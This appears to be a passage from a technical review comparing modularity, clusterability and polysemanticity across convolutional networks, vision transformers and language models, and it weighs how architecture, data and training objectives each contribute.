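Network Dissection matches units to concepts but doesn't test what the network uses those units for. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) tested which weights a network needs for each task. They trained a network, froze its weights, and learned a mask for one of its tasks. The mask keeps or deletes each weight, and a penalty on the number kept favors deleting those the task doesn't need. The remaining weights are the subnetwork for that task, and its overlap with another task's subnetwork shows how much the two share.

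They distinguished two properties people expect of a modular system: specialization, where different functions use different weights, and reuse, where the same function uses the same weights wherever it is needed. The networks often specialized but seldom reused weights. For instance, a network that had to add two separate pairs of numbers tended to learn addition twice, in largely different weights. An engineer would call that poor modular design, but it counts as modular under the definition of functional modularity used for ablation, because one addition could be damaged while the other kept working.

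Csordás and colleagues studied fully connected, recurrent and convolutional networks as well as transformers, but did not make a controlled comparison between them. The convolutional networks classified small photographs, while the transformers solved mathematics problems written as text, so any difference in mask overlap between the two could be due to the task. The failure to reuse weights is more informative because it appeared in several architectures, so it is unlikely to be specific to one.

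Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) came closer to a fair comparison in *Break It Down*. They gave networks tasks that combine two simpler ones, such as finding the odd image out using a rule about both the number of shapes and whether one is inside another. They used masks to find a subnetwork for one of the simpler tasks and tested whether it could do that task but not the other. They then removed the subnetwork and tested whether the rest of the network could do the other task but not the first. Together, the two tests come close to a double dissociation.

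Their image models were a ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), all tested on the same kinds of visual task. They tested a small version of BERT, a transformer for text, on grammatical tasks such as matching a verb to its subject. They often found separable subnetworks, but not in every model and task, and found them more reliably in models pretrained without labels. This is good evidence that separable subnetworks occur in both convolutional networks and transformers. It is weaker evidence about which has more of them, because the masking method can miss a subnetwork that exists, and it may work better in some designs than in others.

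### Clusters in the weights of ImageNet models

Filan and colleagues measured the n-cut of six convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, using one copy of each downloaded from a public software package. The table lists the networks from least to most accurate. A lower n-cut and a larger gap from the shuffled copies both indicate more modularity.

| Network | Accuracy | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Gap |
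|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.2% | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 70.8% | 7.80 | 8.21 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 70.9% | 7.33 | 7.66 | 0.33 |
| ResNet-34 | 72.2% | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 4.13 | 4.19 | 0.06 |
| Inception-V3 | 77.6% | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0.03 |

The more accurate a network in this group is, the lower its n-cut, without exception. Depth may explain this, because the more accurate networks are mostly also deeper, and depth lowers the n-cut even in networks that have learned nothing. The matching order is therefore not good evidence that modularity makes a network accurate, or the reverse. The gaps support this reading, since they are almost always smaller in the more accurate networks. Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut and the smallest gap, and ResNet-18 has the highest n-cut and the largest gap.

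A network's family predicts little about how clusterable it is. The three ResNets range from 7.90 to 4.13, and both VGGs fall inside that range. VGG-19 is more clusterable than ResNet-18 but less clusterable than ResNet-50, so the result of comparing it with a single ResNet depends on which ResNet is chosen.

The same study contains a better-matched comparison, though only between small networks. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks and small convolutional networks on two datasets of 28 × 28 pixel images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The objective and the optimizer were the same. There were five networks of each design per dataset, and each network counted as relatively clusterable if its n-cut was lower than those of all 50 shuffled copies. These are the results before any pruning:

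| Networks that beat all their shuffles | No regularization | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Small convolutional | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Applying weight decay of the same strength to both designs reversed their ranking, making the convolutional networks the more clusterable ones when they had been the less clusterable ones without it. A comparison under a single training recipe can't reveal this interaction, because it would find only one of the two rankings.

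The two designs still weren't fully matched. The fully connected networks trained for 20 passes over the data in batches of 128 images, and the convolutional ones for 10 passes in batches of 64. The graphs also differed in which layers they included. These differences might explain why one design scores higher than the other under a given training recipe, but they don't easily explain a reversal of that ranking, since they were the same with and without weight decay. It is unknown whether large networks behave this way.

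### Hundreds of vision models at once

Six networks are too few to separate depth, accuracy and family. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) tested more than 70 million units across 835 vision models. They automated the test from the nine-model study by replacing the participants with a model of how people judge image similarity. This model selects whichever of the two new images looks more like the most activating examples and less like the least activating ones. The automated scores predicted human performance well.

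Comparisons between architectures have found that more accurate models tend to have less interpretable units. If that relation is general, any two architectures that differ in accuracy will also tend to differ in their interpretability scores, and accuracy depends on data and training as much as on architecture.

The automated score probably has the same flaw that was behind the reversed order of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 in Colin and colleagues' work. It also uses the least activating images, so the correct answer can be found by elimination. The score's agreement with people does not rule this out, because they used the same shortcut.

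Sampling 835 models does not by itself separate the effect of architecture from that of training, because newer architectures tend to come with newer training recipes and larger training sets. But public collections also contain many pairs of models with the same architecture and different training. Score differences within these pairs would show how large a gap between architectures has to be before it is worth explaining. If two ResNet-50s differ by as much as the average ResNet differs from the average transformer, the average difference is weak evidence about architecture.

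### Are vision transformers more polysemantic?

Several recent papers treat it as established that vision transformers have more polysemantic units than convolutional networks. Much of the direct evidence comes from *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025). SemanticLens describes units automatically. It collects the images that activate a unit most, crops each one to the relevant part, and uses a large pretrained vision model to turn each crop into a vector. Crops with similar content get vectors that point in similar directions.

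Dreyer and colleagues derive two scores from these vectors. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of a unit's images:

clarity = average of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i ≠ j

For polysemanticity, an algorithm splits the images into two clusters, and the score measures how far apart the clusters' summed vectors, V₁ and V₂, point:

polysemanticity = 1 − cos(V₁, V₂)

The two scores can give different results. In an invented example, two units have ten images each. Unit A responds to dogs in five images and boats in the other five. Unit B responds to something abstract, so its ten images are all loosely related.

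| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity within each half | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Similarity between the halves | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Polysemanticity | 0.88 | 0.23 |

The units are almost equally unclear, but only A is polysemantic in the usual sense. Dreyer and colleagues compared the clarity of units in ResNets and ViTs, found that the ResNets' units were clearer, and suggested that superposition was the cause. However, a network with more abstract features would also have low clarity, even if each unit carried just one feature.

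The two groups were trained differently. The three ViTs were pretrained on ImageNet-21k or ImageNet-12k, which have many more categories than the thousand in standard ImageNet, and then fine-tuned on standard ImageNet. The ResNets whose labels state their training data were trained only on standard ImageNet. Units that formed while a network was learning thousands of extra categories may well respond to things that look unrelated in standard ImageNet photographs. A more extensively trained ResNet-50 also had clearer units than an ordinary one with the same architecture, so the training recipe matters too.

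The measurement also treated the two groups differently, in three ways:

- For ResNets, a method that traces a unit's activity back to individual pixels decided where to crop. It didn't work for ViTs, so Dreyer and colleagues used an enlarged map of the unit's activity over the image patches. This map is coarser, and any extra background in the crops lowers clarity.
- The measured units in a ResNet come after a ReLU and are never negative. Those in a ViT can be negative, so Dreyer and colleagues counted each one twice, once for its highest and once for its lowest activity. If only one end of a unit carries a clear feature, the other end drags down the average.
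- More than 200 people helped to check that the scores match human judgement, and the correlations were above 0.74. All the units they judged came from ResNets, so whether the scores work equally well for ViTs is untested.

There is still a good reason to expect some difference. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a ReLU lets one associate high activity with a specific pattern, whereas ViTs often lack ReLUs. The layer they measured in a ViT is the end of the residual stream, whose coordinates need not line up with features. If this explains the difference, it is caused by the lack of an activation function at the measured layer, and attention may have little to do with it. Comparing ResNet channels with the neurons inside a ViT's MLPs, which do have an activation function, would test this.

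Dreyer and colleagues also trained several convolutional networks on a small subset of ImageNet for 100 passes with the same learning rates. They did this to study regularization, but the networks without dropout also provide a matched comparison of architectures:

| Network | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 41.8% | 83.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 45.0% | 91.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 47.1% | 89.6% |

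The ResNets are clearer but also more polysemantic, so which design looks better depends on the score. The differences in clarity are modest, and ResNet-50 scored from 44.3% to 47.7% in runs that appear to repeat these settings. Among downloaded models, by contrast, Dreyer and colleagues describe VGG-16 as having many polysemantic units and a large ResNet as having specialized ones. Some of that difference may come from how those models were trained.

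*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim that ViTs are more polysemantic than convolutional networks and cites three works for it. Of these, only SemanticLens compared the two kinds of vision model. The others are a paper on text transformers and Elhage and colleagues' study of toy models.

Kim and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of three ViTs: one trained on labelled images; CLIP, which learned to match images with captions; and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. In a blind test, people rated the SAE directions as more interpretable than raw neurons at every layer. SAE directions also explained the labelled-image ViT's decisions better. Small circuits of them recovered 94.1% of its score for the right class, averaged over circuit sizes, compared with 61.4% for circuits of raw neurons. So these ViTs have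 features that don't line up with their neurons. Finding out whether this mismatch is larger than in a convolutional network would require the same experiment on one.

Some features in the ViT resemble those in InceptionV1. In an early layer of the ViT, Kim and colleagues found directions that respond to curves at particular angles and together cover all angles. A more complex curve detector gets its input from simpler curve and line detectors, which in turn depend on colour contrast. Researchers had already described nearly the same arrangement in InceptionV1, where single channels detect the curves. The two architectures may therefore learn similar features and differ mainly in whether individual units represent them. That would make their units differ in monosemanticity, but it would not imply that the ViT's features are harder to separate.

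An editing experiment provides similar evidence, since a ViT full of polysemantic units still allowed a fairly clean edit. Kim and colleagues examined seven ImageNet classes that the model recognized partly by irrelevant cues, such as graffiti for freight cars. For each class, they ablated a single SAE direction, chosen by inspecting one image. They then measured how well the model's score distinguished real examples from images that contain only the irrelevant cue. This measure rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% before, 84.8% after).

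### Specialized neurons in large language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found that ablating a few neurons did not damage many abilities at once in six language models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Such broad damage would be expected if transformers spread every function over the same neurons.

They used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as "the key" and "the keys" followed by a choice between "is" and "are". The procedure has three steps:

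1. Run both versions of a problem through the model and record the activity of every MLP neuron.
2. Multiply the change in each neuron's activity by the gradient, meaning how strongly a small change in that activity would shift the model's preference between the two answers. This estimates what would happen if the neuron's activity came from the other version.
3. Select the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, replace their activity in a different task, and measure the drop in accuracy.

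The third step is needed because the second gives only an approximation. On average, tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of their top neurons, and tasks from different domains shared 3.0%. Ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy on other tasks by an average of 25.9% in the same domain and 2.5% in other domains.

| Domain whose neurons were ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
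|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Because the effect runs both ways, this is a double dissociation between groups of ordinary neurons, found without first searching for special directions. Replacing the activity with zero or with its average gave similar results. The separation is clearest for language and much less clear for social reasoning, where even the drop inside the domain is small.

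These results are compatible with polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and semicolons is polysemantic, but ablating it won't impair arithmetic if both features matter only for language tasks. Han and colleagues tested the separation of broad abilities, which is coarser than the separation of individual features. They also looked at only one neuron in a thousand for each task, and the rest may be far more mixed.

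The study doesn't show that the transformer architecture causes this specialization. GPT-2, an older and much smaller transformer, separated language from everything else but separated the three kinds of reasoning no better than chance. Transformers can evidently lack this organization, and the newer models differ from GPT-2 in size, data and ability, among other things. Specialization also occurs in other architectures. Han and colleagues cite work by Dobs and colleagues (2022) in which convolutional networks that learned to recognize both faces and objects developed a separate subnetwork for each. These two studies can't establish which architecture separates functions better, because they share neither tasks nor a scale.

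### Transformers and recurrent models trained on the same text

Language models offer a better chance of a matched comparison, because some developers have deliberately trained new architectures on the same text as existing transformers. Gu and Dao introduced Mamba in 2023. It is a state-space model, which processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a transformer can draw on every earlier token through attention. They trained versions of Mamba on the Pile, a public text collection, with the same tokenization and training length (about 300 billion tokens) as the Pythia transformers, which also used the Pile. RWKV, a recurrent design, has versions trained on the Pile too. Data, objective and length of training are close to equal across the three, although optimizer settings such as the learning rate differ.

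In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on a Mamba model with 130 million weights and a Pythia model with 160 million. They matched each feature to the one in the other model whose activity on the same text correlated with it most strongly. Most features had a similar counterpart. The two models also had comparable circuits for continuing a repeated sequence, though Mamba moved information about a token into its running summary one position late.

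With data and objective matched, two quite different architectures largely learned the same features. They may still differ in modularity, because the same features could overlap heavily in one model and hardly at all in the other. This could be tested directly by comparing the angle between two features in one model with the angle between their counterparts in the other, or by ablating a feature in each model and recording the side effects. Either test could use the existing language models, but would need to allow for differences in how well the SAEs fit each architecture.

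Steering is closer to a test of separation. To steer a model, a researcher averages the difference in activations between prompts that show a behaviour and prompts that don't, then adds this direction to the activations while the model runs. If the behaviour has a fairly separate direction, steering should change the behaviour and leave the model's other abilities intact.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* that steering, a method developed for transformers, also works on recurrent models. One comparison paired a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a transformer of about 3 billion. Both were trained on the SlimPajama text collection and then fine-tuned on the same chat data. The researchers also steered RWKV-v5, but it was trained on a different, multilingual collection, so its results are weaker evidence about architecture.

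The success of steering in Mamba is evidence that behaviours can have usable directions without attention. But it is only half of a dissociation, which also requires that unrelated abilities stay intact. A direction that makes a model more flattering might also make it worse at arithmetic. To find out whether this happens more in one architecture than in the other, unrelated abilities would have to be tested in both at the same steering strength.

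### What each comparison held equal

The table lists the comparisons. "Recipe" excludes the objective, which has its own column, and "measurement" refers to whether the researchers applied the measure in the same way to each architecture. The table omits Han and colleagues and Kim and colleagues because their main experiments cover only transformers.

| Comparison | Data | Objective | Recipe | Size | Measurement |
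|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues: four convolutional designs | Equal within each dataset | Equal | Different | Different | Same |
| Csordás and colleagues: several designs | Mostly different | Mostly different | Different | Different | Same |
| Lepori and colleagues: two ResNets and a ViT | Equal within each task | Equal | Partly equal | Different | Same |
| Filan and colleagues: six ImageNet models | Equal | Equal | Not matched | Different | Same |
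| Filan and colleagues: small fully connected and convolutional networks | Equal | Equal | Mostly equal | Different | Different graphs |
| Zimmermann and colleagues: 835 vision models | Different | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| Dreyer and colleagues: downloaded ResNets and ViTs | Different | Both classify images | Different | Different | Different crops and units |
| Dreyer and colleagues: VGG-13 and ResNets on a small dataset | Equal | Equal | Equal | Different | Same |
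| Wang and colleagues: Mamba and Pythia | Equal | Equal | Partly equal | Close | Same |
| Paulo and colleagues: Mamba and BTLM | Equal | Equal | Partly equal | Close | Same |

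## How much comes from the data and the training objective?

Most published comparisons between architectures also changed the data, the objective or both. Researchers can isolate the effect of these factors by keeping the architecture fixed and changing only the data or the objective. In small networks, such changes can make a modularity score several times larger. Evidence from large networks is more limited, because models that differ in objective usually differ in training data too.

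### Two images at once

Filan and colleagues suspected that networks become clusterable when different parts can work on different things. To test this, they took the images of handwritten digits and clothing they had used before, squeezed each to half its width, and put them side by side in pairs. In the "same" version, both images belong to one class, and that class is the label. In the "different" version, the two classes are random and the label is the last digit of their sum, so a 7 next to an 8 has the label 5.

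The "different" version should favour separate groups of neurons, because one group could recognize the left image and another the right without interacting until the final addition. In the "same" version, either image alone gives the answer.

Convolutional networks need a different layout for the two images. Because these networks share weights across positions, the same channel would detect a stroke on the left and on the right, and there would be little reason for the network to split. Filan and colleagues therefore put the two images in separate input channels, like the red and green channels of a colour photograph.

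The table gives results before pruning for five networks of each kind. The gap is the relative measure of how far the n-cut lies below the average n-cut of the shuffled copies.

| Network and images | n-cut, same | n-cut, different | Gap, same | Gap, different | Beat all shuffles, same | Beat all shuffles, different |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | 10.04 | 9.87 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
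| Fully connected, clothing | 9.78 | 9.88 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Convolutional, digits | 10.70 | 10.55 | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Convolutional, clothing | 10.70 | 10.52 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

In fully connected networks, the "different" version always gave a larger gap, about seven times as large for digits. But the absolute measure, n-cut, fell for digits and rose for clothing, which would make the clothing networks less modular. It rose because the "different" task gave those networks a mix of strong and weak weights that clusters poorly when arranged at random. The average n-cut of their shuffled copies rose from 9.92 to 10.25, and the better arrangement of weights in the trained networks only partly offset this. The two measures also gave conflicting results for pruned networks.

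The "different" task is also harder. Test accuracy dropped from 99% to 93% on digits and from 94% to 72% on clothing. Some of the extra clusterability might therefore come from the task's difficulty rather than its division in two. Training networks on an equally hard task that doesn't divide would help distinguish the two explanations.

The convolutional networks are more modular on the "different" version by both measures, but the change in the gap is small, and after pruning no network is more modular than all of its shuffles. This doesn't show that convolutional networks respond less to separable data, because links that sum nine weights vary less, which compresses the scale. The graph also leaves out the input channels, where the two images enter, and the final fully connected layers, where the network could combine its answers.

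### Clusters without separate parts

Several other experiments by Filan and colleagues, all on fully connected networks, weaken the case that clusters show a network has divided its problem sensibly.

One dataset mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines for the network to count. If separate regions of the network handled the two types of picture, its n-cut should be lower than that of a network trained on either type alone. After pruning, the two ways of mixing them gave n-cuts of 7.96 and 8.26, between the 7.36 for lines alone and the 8.88 for digits alone.

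Shared sub-problems seemed to increase modularity more. Filan and colleagues trained networks to compute 512 polynomials of two numbers, *x* and *y*, at once. Each polynomial is a sum of terms drawn from the same set of nine, such as *x*² or *x*²*y*. Each term appears in half of the polynomials, so computing it once and reusing it saves work. After pruning, the gap between these networks and their shuffled copies was 1.29, compared with 0.30 for networks trained on ordinary digits. However, the polynomial networks also had 512 outputs instead of 10 and a different loss function, so the shared terms may not account for all of the increase.

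The most awkward result comes from networks that Filan and colleagues trained on unstructured data, images of random pixels with random labels. With 60,000 images, the networks could not learn the labels, and their n-cut before pruning had not changed from its initial value even after 1,000 passes through the data. With only 3,000 images, the networks trained without dropout memorized every label. After pruning, all ten of these networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. Their average n-cut was 8.75, slightly lower than the 8.88 for networks trained on real digits.

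So clusters appeared when the networks learned something, not from weight updates alone, but what they learned didn't have to divide into natural parts. A structural score can therefore depend on how well a network has fitted its data as well as on how the data divide, and two architectures may differ in modularity because they fit their data to different degrees.

### A separable task with too many links

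A network can mix functions across its parts even when its task divides perfectly into subtasks. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network from two recurrent sub-networks of 100 neurons each and showed each sub-network its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one sub-network's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other sub-network's digit otherwise. Each sub-network could recognize its own digit, so the only information it needed from the other was whether the other digit was odd.

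The task stayed the same throughout. Béna and Goodman varied only *p*, the fraction of the 10,000 possible links in each direction that the network had. For this design, the structural modularity score is

Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p)

It is 0 when every link exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as the links disappear.

They measured specialization in three ways:

- They passed each sub-network's output through a bottleneck of five neurons, retrained only the final readout, and tested how well it could name each digit.
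- They learned a mask that kept the 5% of weights most useful for naming one digit, then counted how many of those weights lay in each sub-network.
- They checked how similar a sub-network's activity stayed when one digit was fixed and the other changed.

A sub-network's specialization is (*m* − *m*′)/(*m* + *m*′), where *m* is its result for its own digit and *m*′ is its result for the other digit. A value of 1 means complete specialization and 0 means none.

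All three measures rose as links became fewer, but only at extremes. The mask measure didn't rise much until *Q* passed about 0.4 (roughly 1,100 links each way), and the other two stayed flat until *Q* passed 0.49 (fewer than 100 links each way). Networks with a *Q* of 0.35, which many people would call modular, showed little or no specialization.

Separable data therefore allowed specialization but did not force it. When the network had spare links, training used them, even though only one fact had to pass through. These are small tanh networks trained on a single task, so the thresholds probably don't apply to other designs. But a larger, densely connected network also has many more links than its task needs, which may be why its functions can mix even on separable data.

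### Which extreme values occur together

The experiments so far changed the data by trial and error. A theory from neuroscience and machine learning gives an exact condition on the data for modularity, at least in a simple kind of network. Suppose the data come from a few underlying properties, called sources, such as an object's position and brightness. Each unit might carry one source or mix several. Earlier theory had shown that units separate the sources if the sources are statistically independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a weaker condition is enough.

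Their network reconstructs the sources exactly and linearly, while keeping its activity and weights small. Activity can't be negative, as with a ReLU. A unit that mixes two sources has the activity s₁ + s₂ + b, and two separate units have s₁ + b′ and s₂ + b″. The constants b, b′ and b″ lift each unit's lowest activity to zero. The cost of a unit is its average squared activity. If the sources average zero and are uncorrelated, the terms for s₁ and s₂ cost the same in both designs, so the comparison comes down to the constants:

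mixing is cheaper if b² < b′² + b″²

If both sources range from −1 to 1, the separate units need b′ = b″ = 1, at a cost of 2. The mixed unit's cost depends on which combinations of source values occur in the data, as three invented datasets show.

| Combinations of (s₁, s₂) in the data | Lowest sum | Cost of mixing, b² | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four corners, (±1, ±1), equally often | −2 | 4 | Separate |
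| Only (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), equally often | −1 | 1 | Mixed |
| The second dataset in 80% of cases, the corners in 20% | −2 | 4 | Separate |

The sources are independent only in the first dataset. In the third, one source is usually zero when the other is at an extreme, so they depend on each other. Separate units are still the better solution, because both sources sometimes reach their lowest values together. The outcome depends on the range of combinations that occur, including rare ones.

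The full theorem covers any number of sources and allows correlations. Subtract the average from each source, and flip its sign if necessary so that its lowest value is no farther from zero than its highest. In the best representation, each unit carries at most one source if and only if

(min w·s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σ (wⱼ min sⱼ)²

for every set of weights **w** that mixes sources. The minima run over the dataset, the angle brackets denote an average, and the first sum covers all pairs of different sources. If the inequality fails for a single **w**, the best representation mixes at least some sources. Dorrell and colleagues give an example in which removing one data point is enough to switch from separate to mixed units.

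They then tried nonlinear networks. One was a ReLU network that took an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which region the pixel was in and where in that region it was. When region and position were independent, each hidden unit encoded one or the other. Removing combinations of region and position at the corners of their range made hidden units mix the two. Other changes, such as removing combinations along the diagonal or adding correlations without emptying the corners, caused less mixing for the same amount of statistical dependence.

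However, the effect of the data depended on the training recipe and activation function. Even independent sources did not separate into different units without the constraints on activity and weights. The theory also assumes more units than sources, so it explains one way units become polysemantic without superposition, but doesn't describe networks that represent more features than they have units.

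Channels after a ReLU meet the theory's condition that activity is never negative, but the residual stream of a transformer does not. The same data might therefore encourage monosemantic units in the channels but not in the residual stream. This extension of the theory is untested, but it gives a reason to expect data and architecture to interact.

### Easy features take up more space

Data can also make some features much more prominent than others, even if the network computes all of them equally well. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small fully connected network on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The network was trained to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). It learned both perfectly, yet the easy feature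 accounted for much more of the variance in the last hidden layer's activity.

The easy feature seems to dominate partly because the network learns it first and partly because there are more ways to compute the hard feature. When Lampinen and colleagues trained on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, the difference between the two shrank but didn't disappear. Hard features also have more possible intermediate steps, and the variance may be spread over these. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and counted all activity related to its four inputs, the difference vanished.

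Features present in 10% of the inputs also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers trained to answer questions about sentences, the identity of a noun explained much more variance near the output than whether it was plural, apparently because the noun has many possible values and plurality has only two. Features that a transformer had to output earlier also tended to explain more variance.

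A feature's prominence and its separateness are different properties. In one fully connected network, Lampinen and colleagues shifted the activity along the direction for the easy feature. This could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test input without changing its answer for the hard feature. Shifting along the hard feature's direction likewise changed only the answer for the hard feature, unless the shift was extremely large. The two features were separable, although one was far more prominent.

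Some measures would miss this. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions along which activity varied most, the network's accuracy stayed perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. SAEs, which can miss rare features, could miss hard ones too, because they are trained to reconstruct as much of the activity as possible.

Architecture can change which features dominate, but its effect can depend on the task. Lampinen and colleagues trained plain convolutional networks and ResNets to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in the same images. Colour took up the most variance in the plain networks and shape did in the ResNets, though both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. When the networks instead had to classify one of three objects in an image and compare the other two, both kinds favoured colour and texture over shape.

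### Text and images differ in several ways

Image classifiers and language models differ in modality, the kind of data that a network receives. Modality combines at least four factors, each of which could affect modularity by itself.

Text and photographs may differ in how often features occur and which ones occur together. Rare features make superposition more likely in Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, and missing combinations of features make mixed units more likely in Dorrell and colleagues' theory.

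**Tokenization.** A language model gives each token its own learned vector, so much of the meaning of a token such as "Paris" is already separated from that of other tokens before the first layer. An image transformer might receive 196 patches of raw pixel values and has to detect even simple edges from them.

**Number of features.** A network benefits more from superposition if its data contain many more useful features than it has units. Nobody has a reliable count of these features for text or photographs.

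Lampinen and colleagues' noun experiment suggests that the number of possible answers can change how prominent a feature is. That number is much larger for GPT-2, which predicts one of 50,257 tokens at every position, than for a standard ImageNet classifier, which assigns one of 1,000 labels to a whole image.

Some of these factors can vary within one modality, which helps to show how strong their effects are. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in AlexNet when it was trained on scenes than when it was trained on photographs of objects. Training on the paired-image datasets changed clusterability, even though the images still showed digits or clothing. A difference between an image model and a language model could therefore come from details of their datasets rather than from anything general about images and text.

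Results from text also suggest that the data largely determine which features a network has, or at least which ones an SAE finds. Mamba and Pythia have similar features, and even transformers with random weights have interpretable ones. Measuring the effect of modality itself would require training the same architectures on both kinds of data.

### Six vision transformers

The objective is hard to study by itself in large models because developers who choose a new objective usually also collect new data. Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers of similar design. Two were supervised classifiers, and the other four (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) learned without class labels.

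The pointing task gave each model a localizability score, shown here out of 100, where 50 corresponds to pointing at a spot of average activity. In a second task, participants described a feature in their own words, and an agreement score measured how similar their descriptions were. After excluding participants who failed quality checks, Colin and colleagues analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

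The heatmaps only estimate where a feature is active, so Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks again with heatmaps from a second method.

| Model | Learned from | Localizability | With second heatmap method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 |
| Supervised ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 |
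| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 |

ViT-B scored highest on all three measures in the table. The four models trained without class labels are about the same size and share a basic architecture, though DINOv2 cuts images into slightly smaller patches. Neither size nor basic architecture can therefore explain the 15-point spread on the original measure. This is good evidence that training has a large effect on how well people understand a vision transformer's features.

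This is much weaker evidence that the objective is responsible. The models also differ in training data, which Colin and colleagues list as a factor they did not examine. Even models with broadly similar objectives can differ by more than the 6.3 points between ViT-B and CLIP. DINOv3 is 8.6 points above DINOv2, and CLIP is 8.3 points above SigLIP.

The supervised model's lead also depends on the heatmap method. With the second method, ViT-B is only 1.4 points above DINOv3, and the smaller supervised model falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remain well behind ViT-B, so the finding that these two score low is more robust than the claim that supervised models beat all the others.

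The choice of features may have helped the supervised models too. Colin and colleagues trained every SAE on ImageNet, then selected the directions that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs. This makes the test more uniform, but it suits models that were trained to classify those images. A model with broader training may have clear features for maps, screenshots or handwriting, which rarely appear in ImageNet, so the SAE would have little chance to learn them.

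Colin and colleagues found that models whose features are active in small, well-defined areas scored higher on how well people understand their features, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They point out that DINOv3's objective explicitly promotes local features, which could explain its lead over DINOv2. Training the same model on the same data with and without that part of the objective would test this directly. The scores are only indirect evidence about modularity, because they don't measure whether one feature can change without affecting others.

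### How the objective arranges information

In *Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how three large vision transformers of the same type arrange information about the distance of objects from the camera. DINOv2 learned by self-distillation, in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself. MAE learned to fill in missing parts of images, and iBOT combined the two approaches.

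Zhou and colleagues trained three decoders on each frozen model to predict distance. The first two, a linear decoder and a small MLP, read each patch separately, but the MLP can also undo nonlinear mixing. The third can combine information across patches. Each decoder's score is the share of its predictions that are close enough to the true distance.

| Model | Linear | Small MLP | Across patches |
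|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.948 |
| iBOT | 0.820 | 0.838 | 0.852 |
| MAE | 0.603 | 0.639 | 0.702 |

The more powerful decoder adds 0.033 for DINOv2 and 0.099 for MAE, so MAE spreads more of its information about distance over several patches or mixes it nonlinearly. But MAE still does far worse than DINOv2 even with the best decoder. So most of the difference between the models may come from how much information they contain, or how much any of these decoders can extract, rather than how neatly they arrange it.

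Zhou and colleagues also found that a few directions carry most of the information the linear decoder uses. For MAE, 32 directions were enough for over 98% of its linear score, while DINOv2 needed at least 64. When they removed the main directions, the decoder's predictions collapsed. This shows where the decoder gets its information, but it doesn't establish a dissociation because they didn't test whether other abilities survived. DINOv2 was also trained on a much larger image dataset than MAE, so here too the objective isn't the only possible cause of the difference between the models.

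### Supervising every layer

A better-controlled test of the objective comes from a single-author preprint. Kerce (2026), in *Engineering Verifiable Modularity in Transformers via Per-Layer Supervision*, trained two transformers with identical layers, data and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). One learned in the usual way, from errors in the predictions of its last layer. The other also had to predict the next token from every earlier layer. Its loss was

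L = L₅ + 0.1 × Σ ((ℓ + 1)/6) × L_ℓ, summed over layers ℓ = 0 to 4

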